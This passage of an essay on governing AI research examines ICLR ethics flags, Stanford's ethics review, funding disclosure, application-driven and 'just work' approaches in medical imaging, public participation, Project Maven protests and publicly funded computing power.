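Reviewers at another leading conference, ICLR, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 446 flagged papers that had reappeared in public after being rejected or withdrawn. Of these, 217 showed no visible response to the concern, and another 153 had mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17%, showed a change in methods or procedures, such as removing people's identities from the data or adding a safety test.

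Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to interviews and spoke to three. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip".

The 17% figure could be too low, because some authors may have abandoned a project after a flag, and the study leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had the most reason to comply. But it could also overstate the flags' effect, since authors revise rejected papers anyway and the study didn't compare flagged papers with unflagged ones. Many flags also concern consent or privacy problems, which an author can fix without reconsidering what the research is for.

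Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review ethics before the experiments are complete. Stanford University has gone further by requiring researchers to complete an early review before they can receive grants from a major university programme. A board examines how their proposed AI projects might harm society (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, in *ESR*).

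In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers who dealt with the board said it had influenced their project's design. They were describing their own projects, and the board's designers collected the answers, so the figure isn't comparable with the 17% at ICLR. Still, the Stanford review reaches researchers while they can easily change their plans, and they must complete it to receive funding. It could become a formality if the board approved every proposal after a standard reply.

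### Disclosure of funding

In 2020 NeurIPS also began requiring authors to declare their funding and competing interests. Such declarations can be useful even in papers that criticise industry. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* criticises the influence of large technology companies and acknowledges support from a US government programme run in collaboration with Amazon. Readers can take this support into account, and may also notice that it didn't prevent the criticism.

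Experiments outside AI suggest that disclosure influences people, though not always in the right way. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less, even when the methods were rigorous. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues, advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough.

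Authors can also copy a disclosure without thinking. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found an identical statement about the use of AI in writing in 95 ICLR submissions. Authors could copy funding disclosures too. Even honest funding disclosures would not stop industrial selection, because a sponsor can disclose every grant and still help its preferred methods spread.

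### Starting from a real problem

David Rolnick and colleagues argued in 2024 that conferences undervalue application-driven research, in which researchers start from a problem such as forecasting floods and choose the data, technique and test to suit it. They contrast this with methods-driven research, where someone invents a general technique and tests it on standard benchmarks. They think the field's reviewing, hiring and teaching hold application-driven research back.

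ICML, the conference that published their argument, let authors label 2025 submissions as application-driven and gave reviewers separate advice on judging them. Showing that this changed what ICML published would require comparing similar papers submitted before and after the change.

Researchers who work on a specific problem can't hide behind a vague goal as easily, because the people who have the problem can say whether the system helped. But researchers still have to choose whose problem to solve, because an employer who wants to know how long warehouse staff spend in the toilet also has a real problem.

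### "AI for just work" in medical imaging

Jin and colleagues tried something more ambitious. They started with a purpose and worked out what it would change in a technical field. Their "AI for just work" has three assumptions:

1. AI models are useful simplifications that can't fully represent complex things such as a living cell, and they depend on human experience and the material world.
2. No workers and no kind of work should be devalued, including unpaid care and the work of labelling data.
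3. The values of work, along with other human, scientific, social and environmental values, come before growth, productivity and efficiency.

From these they derive four properties that AI should have:

1. Researchers define, design and test it around real tasks.
2. They examine its limitations thoroughly as a matter of course.
3. People can refuse both the AI and the collection of their data.
4. Its design tries to improve workers' rights and power.

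The first assumption, for example, leads to the first two properties. If every model leaves something out, researchers need to test each model where people will use it and look for what is missing.

Jin and colleagues then applied the scheme to medical image synthesis. Their first recommendation is to label synthetic images everywhere they appear, including in papers, code and software. They argue that a realistic synthetic scan matches the scans and medical knowledge used to build the generator, but this doesn't show that any patient has ever had what it depicts. To show that, researchers would have to find such a patient, which would usually cost more than collecting real scans. Doctors normally assume that a scan came from a patient, so an unlabelled synthetic one can mislead them however realistic it looks. Anyone who trains a diagnostic program on synthetic scans should disclose that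 too.

Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) warn in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* that medical AI's growing reliance on synthetic data can produce unwarranted confidence.

The second recommendation is to start from a clinical need. Jin and colleagues reviewed two published image generators and found that both began from technical aims, such as producing larger datasets or trying new text-to-image methods. They suggested using synthetic images to help programs outline wounds when real pictures are very scarce, or generating scenes for surgical practice from a user's description.

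They also propose five phases of testing for programs trained on synthetic images, modelled on drug trials.

| Phase | How researchers test the program | Equivalent in drug research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On data held back from the original collection | Cells or animals |
| 1 | On data from an outside source | Tens of healthy volunteers |
| 2 | With clinicians using it, on outside data | Up to hundreds of patients |
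| 3 | In a randomised trial in clinical settings | Hundreds to thousands of patients |
| 4 | By monitoring its long-term effects after release | Patients who receive the treatment |

A program that had become worse at recognising rare tumours could still do well in phase 0 if the original collection contained few of them. Later phases would be more likely to reveal the problem, though even a large trial might include too few patients with rare tumours. Under the proposal, a team that had completed only phase 0 would have to say it didn't know how the program would perform in a hospital.

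Jin and colleagues wrote a checklist to support a right to refuse. It helps patients, doctors and regulators question whether a system is appropriate, but it can't give a radiologist the power to refuse, which would have to come from a hospital or a law.

Jin and colleagues say they have applied the scheme only once so far, and they leave measuring its effects to future work. The two generators they reviewed were already published, so the review produced recommendations but changed neither generator. Most of the recommendations also follow from ordinary medical science, so someone who puts economic growth first could still want honest labels and proper trials. A harder test of the second and third assumptions would be a case where synthetic images let a hospital employ fewer radiographers, because the scheme would then conflict with the hospital's budget.

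The recommendations could become a formality too. *Med-K2N* (2025), a paper on generating missing types of scan, says in its ethics statement that the researchers do "not anticipate specific negative impacts". It sensibly adds that synthetic images need clinical validation and regulatory approval. But these sentences would fit almost any paper on the subject, and a laboratory could include them without changing an experiment.

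### Better goals and a positive vision

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer three remedies for the six traps they associate with AGI. They want researchers to state highly specific goals, pursue many goals by many routes, and give more people a say in choosing them, including users, experts in other fields and the people who label data.

Specific goals leave developers less room to decide privately what a goal means. "Halve the time patients wait for a scan result" is better than "transform healthcare" because everyone can see whether it failed. But a specific goal can serve a sponsor as easily as a vague one. Having several goals helps against selection only if each gets money and computing power. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest spreading computing power more evenly, but they don't say who would make companies do this.

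They also don't propose a way to test whether their remedies work. This is common in position papers, which argue for a view about the field. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) found many claims that researchers could make testable, but almost no papers that stated the test.

In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (Schneier on Security, November 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders call for a more hopeful approach. They cite a 2023 survey of 232 scientists in which concern about generative AI in daily life outweighed excitement by nearly three to one. They fear that scientists who see AI as a lost cause will leave others to guide it. They ask scientists to push for a more ethical industry, document harmful uses, use AI to help communities, and prepare universities and other institutions for its effects.

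Keeping sceptics in the field could weaken one selection effect, where people with doubts leave and enthusiasts stay. But AI companies already have plenty of positive visions, and "benefiting society" is as vague in a scientist's essay as in a mission statement. Schneier and Sanders's examples are more useful because people can check them. One example is translation for sign languages and Indigenous African languages, where the people who use those languages can say whether it works.

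### Public participation

In *A Human-Centered Approach to Identifying Promises, Risks, & Challenges*, Morrison, Mathur and colleagues (2025) asked medical students, trainee radiologists and radiologists to try a model that generates CT scans from text. This revealed technical problems and risks specific to medicine, which developers could then fix, but the participants were assessing a model that already existed.

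Anthropic gave the public more influence in 2023, when it and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on those rules, so the public's participation changed what it built. But the company had already decided to make a chatbot, so the participants influenced only how it should behave.

In British medicine, the James Lind Alliance brings patients, carers and clinicians together to rank the questions they most want research to answer. In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared these priorities with registered trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in the priorities, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials.

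The comparison shows that patients and clinicians want a different research agenda from the one companies fund, and that asking them doesn't by itself change what gets funded. Real meetings like these avoid one weakness of Kitcher's well-ordered science, which relies on guessing what an imaginary assembly would choose. But participants would need to control at least part of a budget to counter selection by funding.

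### Project Maven and the right to refuse

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, a programme to analyse drone footage with AI. When Google employees learned that their company was helping, more than 3,000 signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

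The protest changed what Google built, but it didn't stop Maven, because other companies, including Palantir, took over the work. By 2024 the US military was using Maven to help find targets for air strikes in the Middle East.

Google's position didn't last either. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after protests against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the promises on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and that December the Pentagon made Google's Gemini models available to its staff. According to press reports in April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for any lawful purpose, although hundreds of employees had asked it to refuse.

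A company can also refuse. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Staff can refuse to serve a hidden interest only after someone discovers it, so refusal depends on their being able to find out what their work is for. Refusal can also leave a company with fewer critics, if the people who object resign or lose their jobs and the company replaces them with people who don't mind. The 2018 protest at Google achieved more than most impact statements have, but management could still change the rules once the pressure had passed.

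### Publicly funded computing power

Governments can give researchers an alternative to company computers. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which offers academics computing time, data and models. Britain opened a supercomputer for AI research, Isambard-AI, in Bristol in 2025.

Of all these methods, public computing power addresses selection by funding most directly, because researchers can use it to run projects that interest no company. But its scale is modest. Isambard-AI has 5,448 specialised chips, about a twentieth of the number used to train a leading model in 2025. This is enough to study existing models or train smaller ones, but not to keep up with the largest companies.

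The American pilot isn't fully independent of industry either, since Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies contribute computing resources and services. The people who allocate computing time also influence what gets studied. If they reward the same benchmark scores as everyone else, academics will do the same research on public computers. As with grants, a simple check would be to compare successful applicants with those who only just missed out. If both groups went on to study the same things, the public computers would have made research cheaper for some people without changing what they studied.
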